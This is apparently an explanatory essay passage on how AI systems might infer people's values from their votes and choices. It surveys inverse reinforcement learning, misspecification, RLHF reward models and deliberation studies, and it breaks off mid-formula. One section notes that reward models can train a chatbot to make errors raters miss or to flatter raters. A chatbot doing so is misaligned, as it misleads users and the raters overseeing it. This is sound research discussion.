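Researchers had already begun to build error models for particular mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote a program that inferred people's preferences, false beliefs and weakness for temptation all at once. It based these inferences on the routes simulated people took through a small town to find somewhere to eat.

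They represented temptation by dividing the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1 + hd$, where $h$ measures impatience. If $h$ is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But if both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the person would rather wait for the $110. Someone like this may set off for a vegetarian café, pass a doughnut shop on the way and buy a doughnut. If she foresees this, she may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

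In one test, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. A program that ignored temptation would infer that the person preferred doughnuts. The program that allowed for temptation gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent also chose the café, though a sample that small could easily produce this result if people were evenly split.

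The routes made this possible, because someone who goes out of her way to avoid a shop gives a clue that her final choice doesn't. A ballot records only the final choice. Suppose the program started with a probability of 50 per cent for the second row of our table, 20 per cent for the third and 30 per cent for the fourth. All three rows predict that 70 per cent of people will vote for B, so these probabilities would be unchanged after a million votes.

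Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to include in their program. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They simulated agents that moved around a grid looking for rewards, some of them short-sighted or overconfident, and trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. They then used the network to infer which rewards would explain the agents' movements.

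Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem shows that an algorithm can't separate values from mistakes without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar situations. They also either started their network off as a near-perfect planner or gave it the true rewards for some of the tasks. They scored each method by how much of the available reward someone would collect by acting on the rewards it inferred. The average score was 86 per cent when the network started as a near-perfect planner and 90 per cent when it had some of the true rewards. Assuming that agents were Boltzmann-rational gave a score of 80 per cent, and assuming that they planned perfectly gave 67 per cent.

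These gains were smaller than they look because neural networks plan imprecisely. For agents with no bias, a method with an exact planner scored 98 per cent and the networks scored about 87, a gap that better networks could close.

Another result from Shah and colleagues is harder to fix with better engineering, and it supports what Christiano had said about prediction. When they left out the near-perfect start, the program's accuracy at predicting what unbiased agents would do in new grids rose from 63.6 to 72.4 per cent, but its score for inferring what the agents wanted fell from 88.5 to 2.6 per cent.

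With a near-perfect start, the algorithm would assume that our voters are mostly right about how to get what they want, so it would favour the second and third rows. That would be a mistake on an issue like the estate tax, where false beliefs are common. The other approach needs some votes whose motives we already know, so that the system can learn how people go wrong and apply that to other votes. But the experiments that corrected Americans' beliefs suggest that people don't go wrong in the same way on every issue.

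### How much harm does the wrong decision model do?

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared what a learning system could infer using the right and wrong models of how they made decisions. Using the wrong model harmed inference much more than the biases did. When the system treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess.

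Something similar can happen with our voters. Suppose they care only about money and wrongly believe that B will make them $847 richer, as in the fourth row. A system compares two hypotheses, that they care only about money ($v = 0$) or that they also care a lot about B's other policies ($v = 2$). It gives each a probability of 50 per cent, sets $k$ at 1, and assumes that everyone knows B will cost them $1,000. People who care only about money would then vote for B 27 per cent of the time, and people who also care about the other policies would do so 73 per cent of the time. After seven votes for B and three for A, the probability the system gives to the wrong hypothesis, $v = 2$, rises from 50 to 98 per cent.

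Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate model of the right bias often did much better than the Boltzmann model. Suppose our system allows for a false belief but gets its size wrong, assuming that voters expect to gain $500 when they actually expect $847. From the same ten votes, it now assigns a probability of 89 per cent to the correct conclusion that they care only about money. But someone had to specify that voters were misinformed and in which direction.

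Their most surprising result was that biased people can reveal more about what they want than rational people do, if the system has the right model of the bias. In their driving example, a driver who plans well ahead merges the same way whether or not she cares much about speed, while a short-sighted driver pulls out to overtake only if she cares about speed a lot. Our voters' inconsistency is useful for the same reason. If they had been identical and perfectly rational, all of them would have voted for B, and we would know only that they preferred him. Because 30 per cent chose A, we can estimate the gap at 0.847, provided that they chose A by chance in the way the Boltzmann formula assumes.

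The mathematical results on misspecification (using a decision model that doesn't match how people really choose) are less encouraging. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferences go wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very mild mismatch can lead to very large errors about what someone wants.

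A $20 mistake about our voters' beliefs is enough to produce such an error. Suppose that money is the only motive in the model and the system assumes each voter expects to lose $10 from B, when they actually expect to gain $10. To explain why 70 per cent chose B, the system then has to give each $1,000 a value of −84.7, when the true value is 84.7.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that most decision models have this weakness when the system is wrong about what people think their actions will lead to, or about how much they care about the future. For example, a person may vote for a law that cuts her taxes now and her health insurance later because she hasn't heard about the insurance cut, because she knows about it but doesn't care much about later years, or because she likes the law for other reasons.

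These results don't contradict the more hopeful finding that approximate models help. Skalse and Abate ask what a system can guarantee, so a single bad case counts against it. Chan and colleagues measured systems' average performance in simulations. The bad cases matter a great deal for a developer who plans to act on the inferred values of millions of people.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, turns the problem around and asks what an AI agent's choices reveal about the agent. Suppose that a woman lets an agent choose her health plan. In Suleymanov's model, the agent follows her preferences with probability $\alpha$ and its own the rest of the time, so it chooses plan $x$ from a menu $S$ with probability

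$$\alpha\,\frac{u_H(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} u_H(y)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{u_A(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} u_A(y)}$$

Here $u_H$ scores the plans by her preferences and $u_A$ by the agent's. Each fraction is a version of the Boltzmann formula.

In one of Suleymanov's examples, the human's scores for three options are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the agent's are 1, 2 and 3, and $\alpha$ is one half. The agent then chooses each option a third of the time. If we remove the third option, the agent chooses the first 7 times in 15 and the second 8 times in 15. A chooser with a single set of Boltzmann preferences would still choose the two equally often, so the change shows that the agent's choices reflect two sets of preferences. By comparing the agent's choices with the human's own, we can recover $\alpha$ and both sets of scores.

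We can usually recover the two sets of scores from the agent's choices alone if there are at least four options and the menus vary, but we can't tell which set belongs to the human. An agent that follows her three times out of four makes the same choices as one that follows her once in four, if we also swap the two sets of preferences. An election between two candidates offers only one menu, so we couldn't recover the two sets of scores from it.

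The framework also takes the human's choices as the standard, which is a problem if she is misinformed. Suppose one of our voters cares only about money and thinks that B will make her richer. She chooses B 70 per cent of the time, but an agent that also cared only about money and knew B's true cost would choose it only 27 per cent of the time. The agent would be misaligned by Suleymanov's measure, even though its choices would serve her better than her own.

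In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by asking a language model how probable it thinks various outcomes are, as well as which option it would choose. They can then work out how much of the harm from a bad decision comes from false beliefs and how much from wrong preferences. If we asked our voters what they expected B to cost them, we could identify the fourth row in the same way. We still could not tell the second row from the third, and we would no longer be using choices alone.

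Other recent methods rely on assumptions that remove part of the problem. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) concludes that "the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself". Its evidence comes from games in which people divide money. As in DeScioli and colleagues' village elections, the experimenter decides what each option pays, whereas a voter in a real election has to work out for herself what a tariff will do. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with imperfect memories but assumes that they understand how their actions affect the world. That could describe someone who has forgotten which party expanded Medicaid, but not someone who is wrong about who pays the estate tax.

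Even when people's beliefs are accurate, their generosity can be hard to separate from self-interest. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that even a system that already knows how altruistic people are may be unable to work out what they want for themselves unless it sees them interact with several groups. A voter in a national election always belongs to the same group, the national electorate.

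### Do chatbots trained on human comparisons inherit the problem?

Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons usually rely on the same formula. A program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that raters prefer. If 70 per cent of raters prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer's score should be 0.847 higher. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) compares this process to inverse reinforcement learning and notes that it is hard to see what the learned reward function rewards.

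Suppose the preferred answer is beautifully written but contains a factual error. The raters may have noticed the error, counted it as a loss of 1 and valued the writing at 1.847. Or they may have missed it and valued the writing at 0.847. The answer scores 0.847 either way. But if the raters missed the error, only 46 per cent of them would have chosen that answer had someone pointed it out. Training on the original score could teach the chatbot to make errors that raters don't notice.

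Some researchers have tried to reduce such errors by adjusting $\beta$, so that the system learns less from judgements it considers unreliable. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), earlier methods set $\beta$ for everyone at once or for a whole type of situation. If a question tends to mislead raters, those methods also discount the raters who got it right. Setting $\beta$ separately for each response could help a good deal, because the system could discount only the raters who made the error. But it first has to judge which raters made the error, so it still needs a model of mistakes.

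Many developers don't try to separate values from mistakes. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) observes that alignment methods tend to treat preferences as concrete expressions of values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made a similar complaint two years earlier.

Developers have some advantages over people who study elections. They can choose which answers raters compare, and they can include questions with known answers to find out which errors raters miss. This works for arithmetic and dates, but less well if raters prefer an answer that flatters them, because developers can't use an answer key to check whether raters want to be flattered.

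## What evidence beyond the choice itself would tell the explanations apart?

An observer can't check a voter's motives directly, but can change something about the election and see whether people vote differently. In the example where 70 per cent chose candidate B, three ordinary explanations fitted equally well.

The table shows what each explanation predicts after two kinds of news. With a correction, voters learn that B will cost each of them $1,000 a year. With a price rise, they hear only that B's plans will cost each of them $1,000 a year more than before.

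| Explanation | Share for B before | After a correction | After a price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| They care about money and other things ($k = 1$) | 70% | 70% | 46% |
| They care little about money ($k = 0.1$) | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| They care only about money and are misinformed ($k = 1$) | 70% | 27% | 46% |

The correction identifies the mistaken voters, because everyone else already knew the cost, but it can't show how much the others care about money. The price rise, which doubles the true cost to $2,000, does show that, but it doesn't identify the mistaken voters, because B now falls short by the same amount for them as for the well-informed voters in the top row. A misinformed voter who expected to gain $847 now expects to lose $153. The well-informed voters value B's other policies at $1,847, which is also $153 less than the new cost.

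With both kinds of news, we can work out everything. If the voters are in fact misinformed, the logarithms of the odds give us three equations:

$$v - kc = 0.847, \qquad v - k(c+1) = -0.153, \qquad v - k = -1$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $k = 1$. The third then gives $v = 0$, and the first gives $c = -0.847$, which is the imaginary gain. Explanations that fit the same data can predict different responses to a change, so the most useful evidence comes from situations where their predictions differ.

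But real voters don't always believe what a researcher tells them. Suppose support for B falls to 53 per cent after the correction. Perhaps 40 per cent of the voters were mistaken and all of them accepted the correction, or perhaps everyone was mistaken but their beliefs moved only 40 per cent of the way from the imaginary gain to the real loss. The same doubt applies to the experiments in which correcting people's beliefs hardly changed their views on policy.

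A price rise can change people's votes only if they notice it. If well-informed voters with a $k$ of 1 took in just $100 of the extra $1,000, support would fall to 68 per cent and we would wrongly conclude that they barely cared about money. Voters also have little reason to respond, since one vote almost never decides the result. DeScioli and colleagues made sure that people in their village elections knew the stakes, but these were only a few cents. Sweden's childcare cap involved substantial sums, but the parties decided whose stakes would change and when.

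### Asking people for their reasons

An observer could also ask voters why they chose as they did. A voter who says that B will make her richer has told us which row of the table she belongs in, and we can check whether she is right about B. Angel Strong's remark about her religious beliefs, for example, was more informative than her ballot.

But people may not give their real reasons for a vote. Most people in the Swedish survey that Jordahl cites disapproved of self-interested voting, so someone who voted that way might claim a nobler motive. Others repeat a slogan about an issue they haven't thought much about.

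A longer conversation may reveal values that a slogan leaves out. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI system should answer three divisive questions. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If a participant offered a slogan such as "Abortion is Murder", the chatbot asked about meaningful choices the participant had made and what they had paid attention to at the time.

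The chatbot then wrote a "values card", which listed only what the participant cared about for its own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, but her card would list only that it is intimate enough to talk in. Where another method might record "tradition", a card from the abortion question is about whether the AI can help the girl find people with more life experience.

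Participants also judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and Klingefjord and colleagues used these judgements to link the values into a "moral graph". Afterwards, 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest.

An interview like this could help to sort Strong's reasons. Her faith would go on the card, but her hope that a businessman would revive the local economy would not, because he was only a means to the revival she wanted. If he failed, she could stop supporting him without changing her values.

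People can feel well represented by a card that is wrong, though. The chatbot wrote the cards, and a fluent, flattering description of one's values is easy to accept. Participants also said the interviews gave them a better idea of what mattered to them, so the interviews may have changed some of the values they were meant to record. And while a card might show that B's voters care about abortion, it wouldn't show whether his position is worth $1,847 or $9,470 to them.

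### A weekend of balanced argument

Some people have never heard the other side's case. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a project that brought 526 registered voters from around the country to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Participants read briefing materials that experts from opposing sides had checked. They discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13, with moderators trained to hide their views, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed. Before and after the event, they confidentially rated each proposal from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

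Democrats and Republicans had been sharply divided on 26 of the proposals. By the end of the weekend, they had moved closer together on 22 of them, while the control group had hardly changed. The table shows some of the largest shifts within a party.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $15 federal minimum wage | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| A government savings bond for every newborn | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
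| Repealing the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |

If these people had voted on a $15 minimum wage the week before, a learning system might have concluded that many Democrats valued the policy highly. But some of them came to worry that a single national minimum would ignore differences between local economies. They probably cared about low-paid workers as much as before and had changed their minds about what would help those workers.

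Everyone who answered the estate tax question had read in it that the tax applied only to individuals worth at least $11 million, a fact many Americans get wrong. Republicans still leaned slightly towards repeal, and their average rating fell only from 5.7 to 5.4 over the weekend, so not knowing who pays the tax can't explain their opinion.

It is harder to say why the people who changed their minds did so. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier events of this kind, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. The discussions must therefore have caused much of the change, and discussions do more than correct beliefs. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them. A Republican who stopped wanting to send undocumented immigrants home may have learned something new about immigration, or may have started to care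 more about immigrants. Both changes would produce the same answer on a questionnaire, but only the first corrects a mistake.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that participants had largely gone back to their old views by July 2020, with no clear effect on policy opinions compared with the control group. If the opinions they held in Dallas were their real ones, they lost most of them within ten months, but treating the later opinions as real would mean that a learning system should disregard the most careful thinking these people had done. Fishkin and colleagues reasonably prefer the views people hold just after hearing the arguments when the purpose is a public consultation, but the choice is harder for an assistant that serves someone for years.

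Strangely, the change in participants' votes seems to have lasted longer than the change in their opinions. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, while the control group favoured him by 4. Some of that difference was probably there from the start, since the participants were better educated and slightly more liberal. But when the researchers predicted votes from people's earlier characteristics, including party and opinions of both candidates, participants with middling policy views still chose Biden more often than predicted.

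Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made participants more politically engaged, so they followed the campaign more closely and connected their votes to their views on policy. If so, their votes also became better evidence of those views. Few developers could fly hundreds of people to Dallas for a similar event, but *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, explores whether automated discussions could reach many more voters.

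### Would people take the choice back?

Another way to find mistakes is to show people that they have broken a rule they accept and let them decide what to do about it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students, who chose between small lotteries.

One of their rules was that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. Suppose a black lottery offers a 20 per cent chance of $10, a grey one a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a white one a 20 per cent chance of $7. Someone who picks black from all three, but grey once white is gone, breaks the rule. A voter breaks it if she supports B in a three-way race but switches to A when a candidate she would never have chosen drops out.

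Participants first decided whether to let each of six such rules choose for them or to choose for themselves. They accepted the rules about 85 per cent of the time. They accepted deliberately silly opposites of the same rules only about 10 per cent of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with everything. But those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. When the researchers showed them the conflict, they changed their lottery choices in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict alone in 37 per cent. (In the few remaining cases, they did something else, such as changing both.)

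*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that people revised their choices to fit a sensible rule more than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules. These were the rule about removing an option, and the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. So asking voters to find their own mistakes may not work for every broken rule.

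They then tested the rule about removing an option on 451 people online. The effect appeared again but was much smaller. People who had accepted the rule and then broken it revised an average of 21 per cent of the choices that broke it, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. More worryingly, 78 per cent accepted the rule and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 per cent must have accepted both. If that many people accept contradictory rules, then saying they accept a rule is weak evidence that it is one of their principles.

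If someone takes a choice back, that is good evidence that it was a mistake, but someone who leaves it alone may have meant it or may not have understood the explanation. Bayle and colleagues suspect that the more complicated rules failed because people didn't understand the explanations, and tax policy is more complicated than any of these lotteries. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose.

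A researcher could try the method on voters who support the Affordable Care Act but want to repeal Obamacare, which is the same law. Most would presumably accept that their two answers should match. The answer they then changed would show whether they cared more about the insurance or about opposing Obama.

### How can a system combine different kinds of evidence?

Since each kind of evidence fails in its own way, a learning system should use several. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave AI researchers a common method for this. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice, even if nobody listed the options. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen that over letting it carry on, so the robot can infer that it was about to do something bad. The system applies the Boltzmann formula to each choice and multiplies the results:

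$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\left(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))\right)}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \exp\left(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))\right)}$$

Here $r$ is a possible reward function, $c_i$ is the person's $i$-th choice and $C_i$ is the set of options she had. The function $\psi_i$ maps each option to what it leads to, and $\beta_i$ is how reliable that kind of feedback is.

Suppose we again start with a probability of 50 per cent that B's voters care about money and other things, 20 per cent that they care little about money and 30 per cent that they are misinformed. If ten of them learn that B will cost them $1,000 and seven still vote for him, the probability that they are misinformed falls from 30 per cent to less than 1. If the cost then doubles to $2,000, and 68 of a hundred voters who learn of it vote for B, the probability that they care little about money rises from 28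 per cent to more than 99.9, whereas even a million ordinary votes could not have told the explanations apart.

Jeon and colleagues also show how a system could use the formula to choose what to ask next, by calculating how much information each kind of feedback is expected to provide. At the start of our example, another ordinary vote would be expected to provide none.

The calculation worked because our explanations included what the voters believed. In the original method, $\psi$ gives the outcome the system expects from an option. A misinformed voter expects a different outcome, so a system that used its own $\psi$ would mistake her false belief for a value. The system can also be wrong about which options a voter had. It might interpret staying at home as a protest against both candidates when the voter had no way of getting to the polling station.

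Multiplying also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of one another once we know the reward function. Suppose a voter's ballot and her stated reason each favour the same explanation by about 2.7 to 1. Together they favour it by about 7.4 to 1, which raises its probability from 50 per cent to 88 per cent. But if both came from the same misleading advertisement, the system has counted one piece of evidence twice, and the probability should be only 73 per cent.

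Later work uses more kinds of feedback but still assumes that people choose roughly what is best by their own reward function. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six kinds, including ratings, corrections and descriptions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) selects feedback from several decision problems, so that each can rule out reward functions that the others allow. In our voting example, changing what B costs can rule out reward functions in the same way. But more kinds of feedback don't make up for a bad model of how people decide. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person could end up with a worse goal than a designer would have written by hand.

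### Can language models find the motive by predicting the vote?

Language models have become good at predicting how people answer surveys, so researchers may be tempted to ask a model instead of running the experiments. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 Americans. The model predicted these people's answers to a long social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. So if someone gave the same answer to 80 per cent of the questions both times, the model would correctly predict about 68 per cent of all her answers.

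Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Delegates to Trustees* that accuracy varies between demographic groups. They tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 100 invented voters. On policies that divide experts, the models' default positions leaned liberal, and the votes they predicted agreed with those defaults 57 to 65 per cent of the time. When the models instead estimated what would serve each voter's long-term interests, agreement rose to between 72 and 83 per cent. Support for increasing immigration, for example, rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The shift was especially large for Republican and low-income voters.

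The voters were invented, so nobody can check the predictions against real ballots. Newer models may also do better. But the result is a reason for caution about using a model to explain why poorer people vote Republican, because a model can predict such a voter's choice correctly and still substitute its own defaults for her interests.

Accurate prediction doesn't require knowing the motive, as the example of B's voters showed. In heavily Republican Jackson County, a model could have predicted Angel Strong's vote without any information about her faith or her insurance. Asking the model why she voted that way wouldn't help much, because its answer would probably repeat the sort of reason that people like her tend to give, including slogans.

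Predicting what happens after a change is a harder test. A model that had correctly identified the motive should be able to predict how many of B's voters would leave him after a correction, or what Strong would do if a candidate opposed abortion but wanted to expand Medicaid. Even a model that passed might only be repeating the results of similar experiments in its training data, so researchers would have to test it on changes nobody had tried.

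## Should an AI serve a voter's interests or the voter's values?

Even if an AI assistant knew exactly why each of its users voted as they did, it would still need a rule for how to use that knowledge. Suppose a woman on Medicaid asks an assistant to mark up a sample ballot for her to take to the polling station. She tells it to pick the Republican for every office and to vote no on the one ballot measure, as she has done for years.

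The assistant knows that the woman cares most about abortion and would give up her insurance to see it banned. The Republican candidate for governor opposes abortion and would cut Medicaid, and his Democratic opponent takes the other side on both. In this year's state senate race, the Democrat is the one who opposes abortion, which she hasn't noticed, and the two candidates agree about Medicaid. The ballot measure would protect her own insurance, but she thinks it would pay for other people's. She would like to keep her insurance if that didn't make an abortion ban less likely.

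In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things people may mean when they say an AI should do what we want. The table shows what five of them imply for her ballot.

| Target | What the assistant goes by | Governor | State senate | Medicaid measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Republican | Republican | No |
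| Expressed intentions | What she means by that | Republican | Democrat | No |
| Revealed preferences | What her past choices show | Republican | Republican | No |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Republican | Democrat | Yes |
| Interests | What is objectively good for her | Democrat | Either | Yes |

Gabriel's sixth target is values, meaning that the assistant does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. If the assistant follows the voter's own morality, it should choose the candidates who oppose abortion. It can't use society's morality to choose, because the election is partly a dispute about what that morality should be.

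The row for interests also depends on how we define interests. I have assumed that her health and financial security decide what is in her interests, but Gabriel's list of what makes a life go well also includes autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. An assistant that marked her ballot against her wishes would damage her autonomy, and perhaps her relationships and self-worth too if her church found out.

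Revealed preferences are a poor guide to this ballot because choices alone can't separate values from mistakes, so an assistant that copies her past votes also copies her errors. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient target, because people's preferences can be misinformed or harmful. Following her informed preferences would produce a ballot that she would probably thank the assistant for. But to work them out, as Gabriel points out, someone has to apply a corrective filter to her actual behavior, and the filter doesn't come from the data. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sorts the technical methods by the same distinction, with inverse reinforcement learning aimed at revealed preferences and methods that try to remove people's biases aimed at informed ones.

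Even a fully informed and perfectly logical person can want to hurt someone. Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI with principles that combine several targets, such as letting people direct the system as they wish unless this would harm others. That principle works well for an assistant that books flights, but it helps much less with voting, because most policies take something from somebody, and the two sides on abortion disagree about who is being harmed.

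### Sympathy and commitment

The interests row leaves out what the economist Amartya Sen called commitment, which is choosing something you expect to leave you worse off than you could have been, because you think it is right. *Rational Fools* (1977) attacks the assumption that people pursue their self-interest in everything they do, and distinguishes commitment from sympathy, in which another person's welfare affects your own. In Sen's example, your concern about torture is sympathy if hearing about it makes you ill. You are acting from commitment if hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

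Sen regarded sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, because a sympathetic person who helps others also relieves her own distress, while acting from commitment does not inherently bring such a reward.

Suppose two well-paid women, Nora and Ines, both vote to expand Medicaid although it will raise their taxes. Nora loses sleep worrying about her uninsured neighbours. Ines doesn't, but she thinks a rich society owes its members health care.

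| | Nora | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the tax on her own welfare | −2 | −2 |
| Effect of her neighbours' insurance on her own welfare | +3 | 0 |
| Weight of duty in her choice | 0 | +3 |
| Utility that explains her vote | +1 | +1 |
| Actual change in her welfare | +1 | −2 |

A system that fits a single utility scale to both women's choices gives them the same number. If the system treats utility as welfare, it will infer that the expansion made Ines better off, when it made her worse off by 2.

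The difference affects what an assistant might do. The assistant could spare Nora most of her distress by keeping the news about her neighbours from her. That would be wrong, but it would increase the quantity the system is meant to increase. Withholding the news would do nothing for Ines, who wants her neighbours to have insurance and isn't trying to feel better.

An economist can add a term for duty to the utility function, and the function will then predict how Ines votes. But it will no longer measure how well her life is going, so a system that maximises it isn't necessarily looking after her. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's view that a choice may be "a compromise among a variety of considerations", and personal welfare may be only one of them.

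Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with several, plus a ranking of those rankings, which he called a metaranking. The woman on Medicaid ranks the candidates for governor once by what they would do for her insurance and once by her faith, and she puts the faith ranking above the insurance one. Several rankings are more useful than one when circumstances change. If the two candidates came to agree about abortion, an assistant that knew both rankings could tell that her insurance would now decide her vote.

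### Can a voter's own values be a mistake?

So far we have taken the woman's values as given. There is a long tradition of arguing that we shouldn't, because people with little power may come to hold values that keep them in that position.

Marxists call this false consciousness, the idea that workers absorb ideas that serve their rulers and mistake those ideas for their own. In 1994, the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed a more modern version, system justification. They argued that people are motivated to see their society as fair, even when it treats them badly, because believing otherwise is distressing. In 2003, Jost and colleagues reported that low-income Americans were more likely than richer ones to say that large pay differences are necessary to make people work hard.

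The philosopher Jon Elster gave a related account in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference. The fox's desires have adjusted to what he can get without his noticing, and not because he learned something about the grapes or chose to want them less.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry region of southern India whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They seem to have felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum concluded that we should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as living in good health, and not only by whether they have what they want. This is the best argument for overriding choices, because a system that learned those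 women's values from their behaviour before the programme might have concluded that they didn't much care about clean water. Gabriel similarly worries that an AI that follows preferences will act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

But the woman on Medicaid is not in the fox's position. She has the grapes, likes them, and would give them up for something that she wants more. Elster's account fits better with a man who has never had health insurance and says that he has never needed it. One could test this by giving him insurance for a year and asking again. (Even that wouldn't be conclusive, since people grow attached to things once they have them, whether or not they wanted them before.)

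System justification theory can also be tested, at least the version that predicts disadvantaged people will defend the system more than others do. In 2013, the psychologist Mark Brandt tested this prediction with large surveys from the United States and many other countries and found little support for it.

A defender could fall back on a looser version. In that version, if a poor conservative says the economy is fair, her contentment is a symptom. If she is furious with liberal elites, her anger is real, but the system has directed it at the wrong people. Because this version fits whatever she says, nothing she says can be evidence for or against it.

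People are also far more likely to suspect poor conservatives than rich liberals of not knowing their own minds, although rich liberals vote against their financial interests at least as often. A lawyer in Connecticut who wants higher taxes on herself may have picked up that opinion from her friends, just as a churchgoer in Kentucky may have picked up hers from her congregation. A developer who wanted to be fair could write a rule that doesn't mention party or income, such as discounting a political value if it costs the holder money and most people around her share it. That rule applies to both women, so a developer who would use it only on the churchgoer must have some other reason for discounting her values.

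One good reason to treat the two voters differently is that losing health insurance harms a poor woman more than a few thousand dollars in tax harms a lawyer, and deprivation makes people lower their hopes. I think this justifies taking more trouble to make sure the poorer woman knows what she might lose by her vote, but not assuming that she would change her mind.

The risk of paternalism is also greater with an AI than with a bossy relative. If a company's software is allowed to treat what users say about their values as a symptom, users can't correct it by talking to it, and the same misdiagnosis can affect millions of people at once. In Nussbaum's example, the programme gave the women a new way to look at their situation, and they became dissatisfied with it themselves, so nobody had to treat what they said as a symptom.

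### Counting some people twice

An assistant that serves one person can respect her views about how others should live without giving those views any special power. The problem changes when a system combines what many people want, as happens when developers train one chatbot on the judgements of many raters.

The usual theoretical argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person, and also the AI system, has preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. Suppose too that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, the system does as well. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone else's:

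$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Harsanyi also argued that the weights should be equal. (The theorem requires people to share the same beliefs about the facts, a condition that no electorate meets.)

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that giving everyone's preferences equal weight can fail to treat people equally. Suppose a town can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. Some residents who never swim still want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences along with the swimmers' own, the swimmers get extra support, and theatre lovers, who have no such admirers, lose out.

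The same thing can happen with public health insurance. Imagine a society of three people who must decide whether to keep it. Ruth relies on the insurance, and Sam and Tess pay for it.

| | What keeping it does for each person | The same, with Tess's concern for Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +5 | +5 |
| Sam | −2 | −2 |
| Tess | −2 | −4 |
| Total | +1 | −1 |

If the system counts only personal effects, the total is positive and the insurance stays. But Tess is fond of Sam and minds his loss as much as her own. When the system includes this, it counts Sam's loss twice and Ruth's gain only once. The total turns negative and Ruth loses her insurance, even though nobody's circumstances have changed.

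In general, let $p_j$ be the effect on person $j$, and let $a_{ij}$ be how much person $i$ cares about it, compared with an equal effect on herself. The sum of everyone's preferences is then

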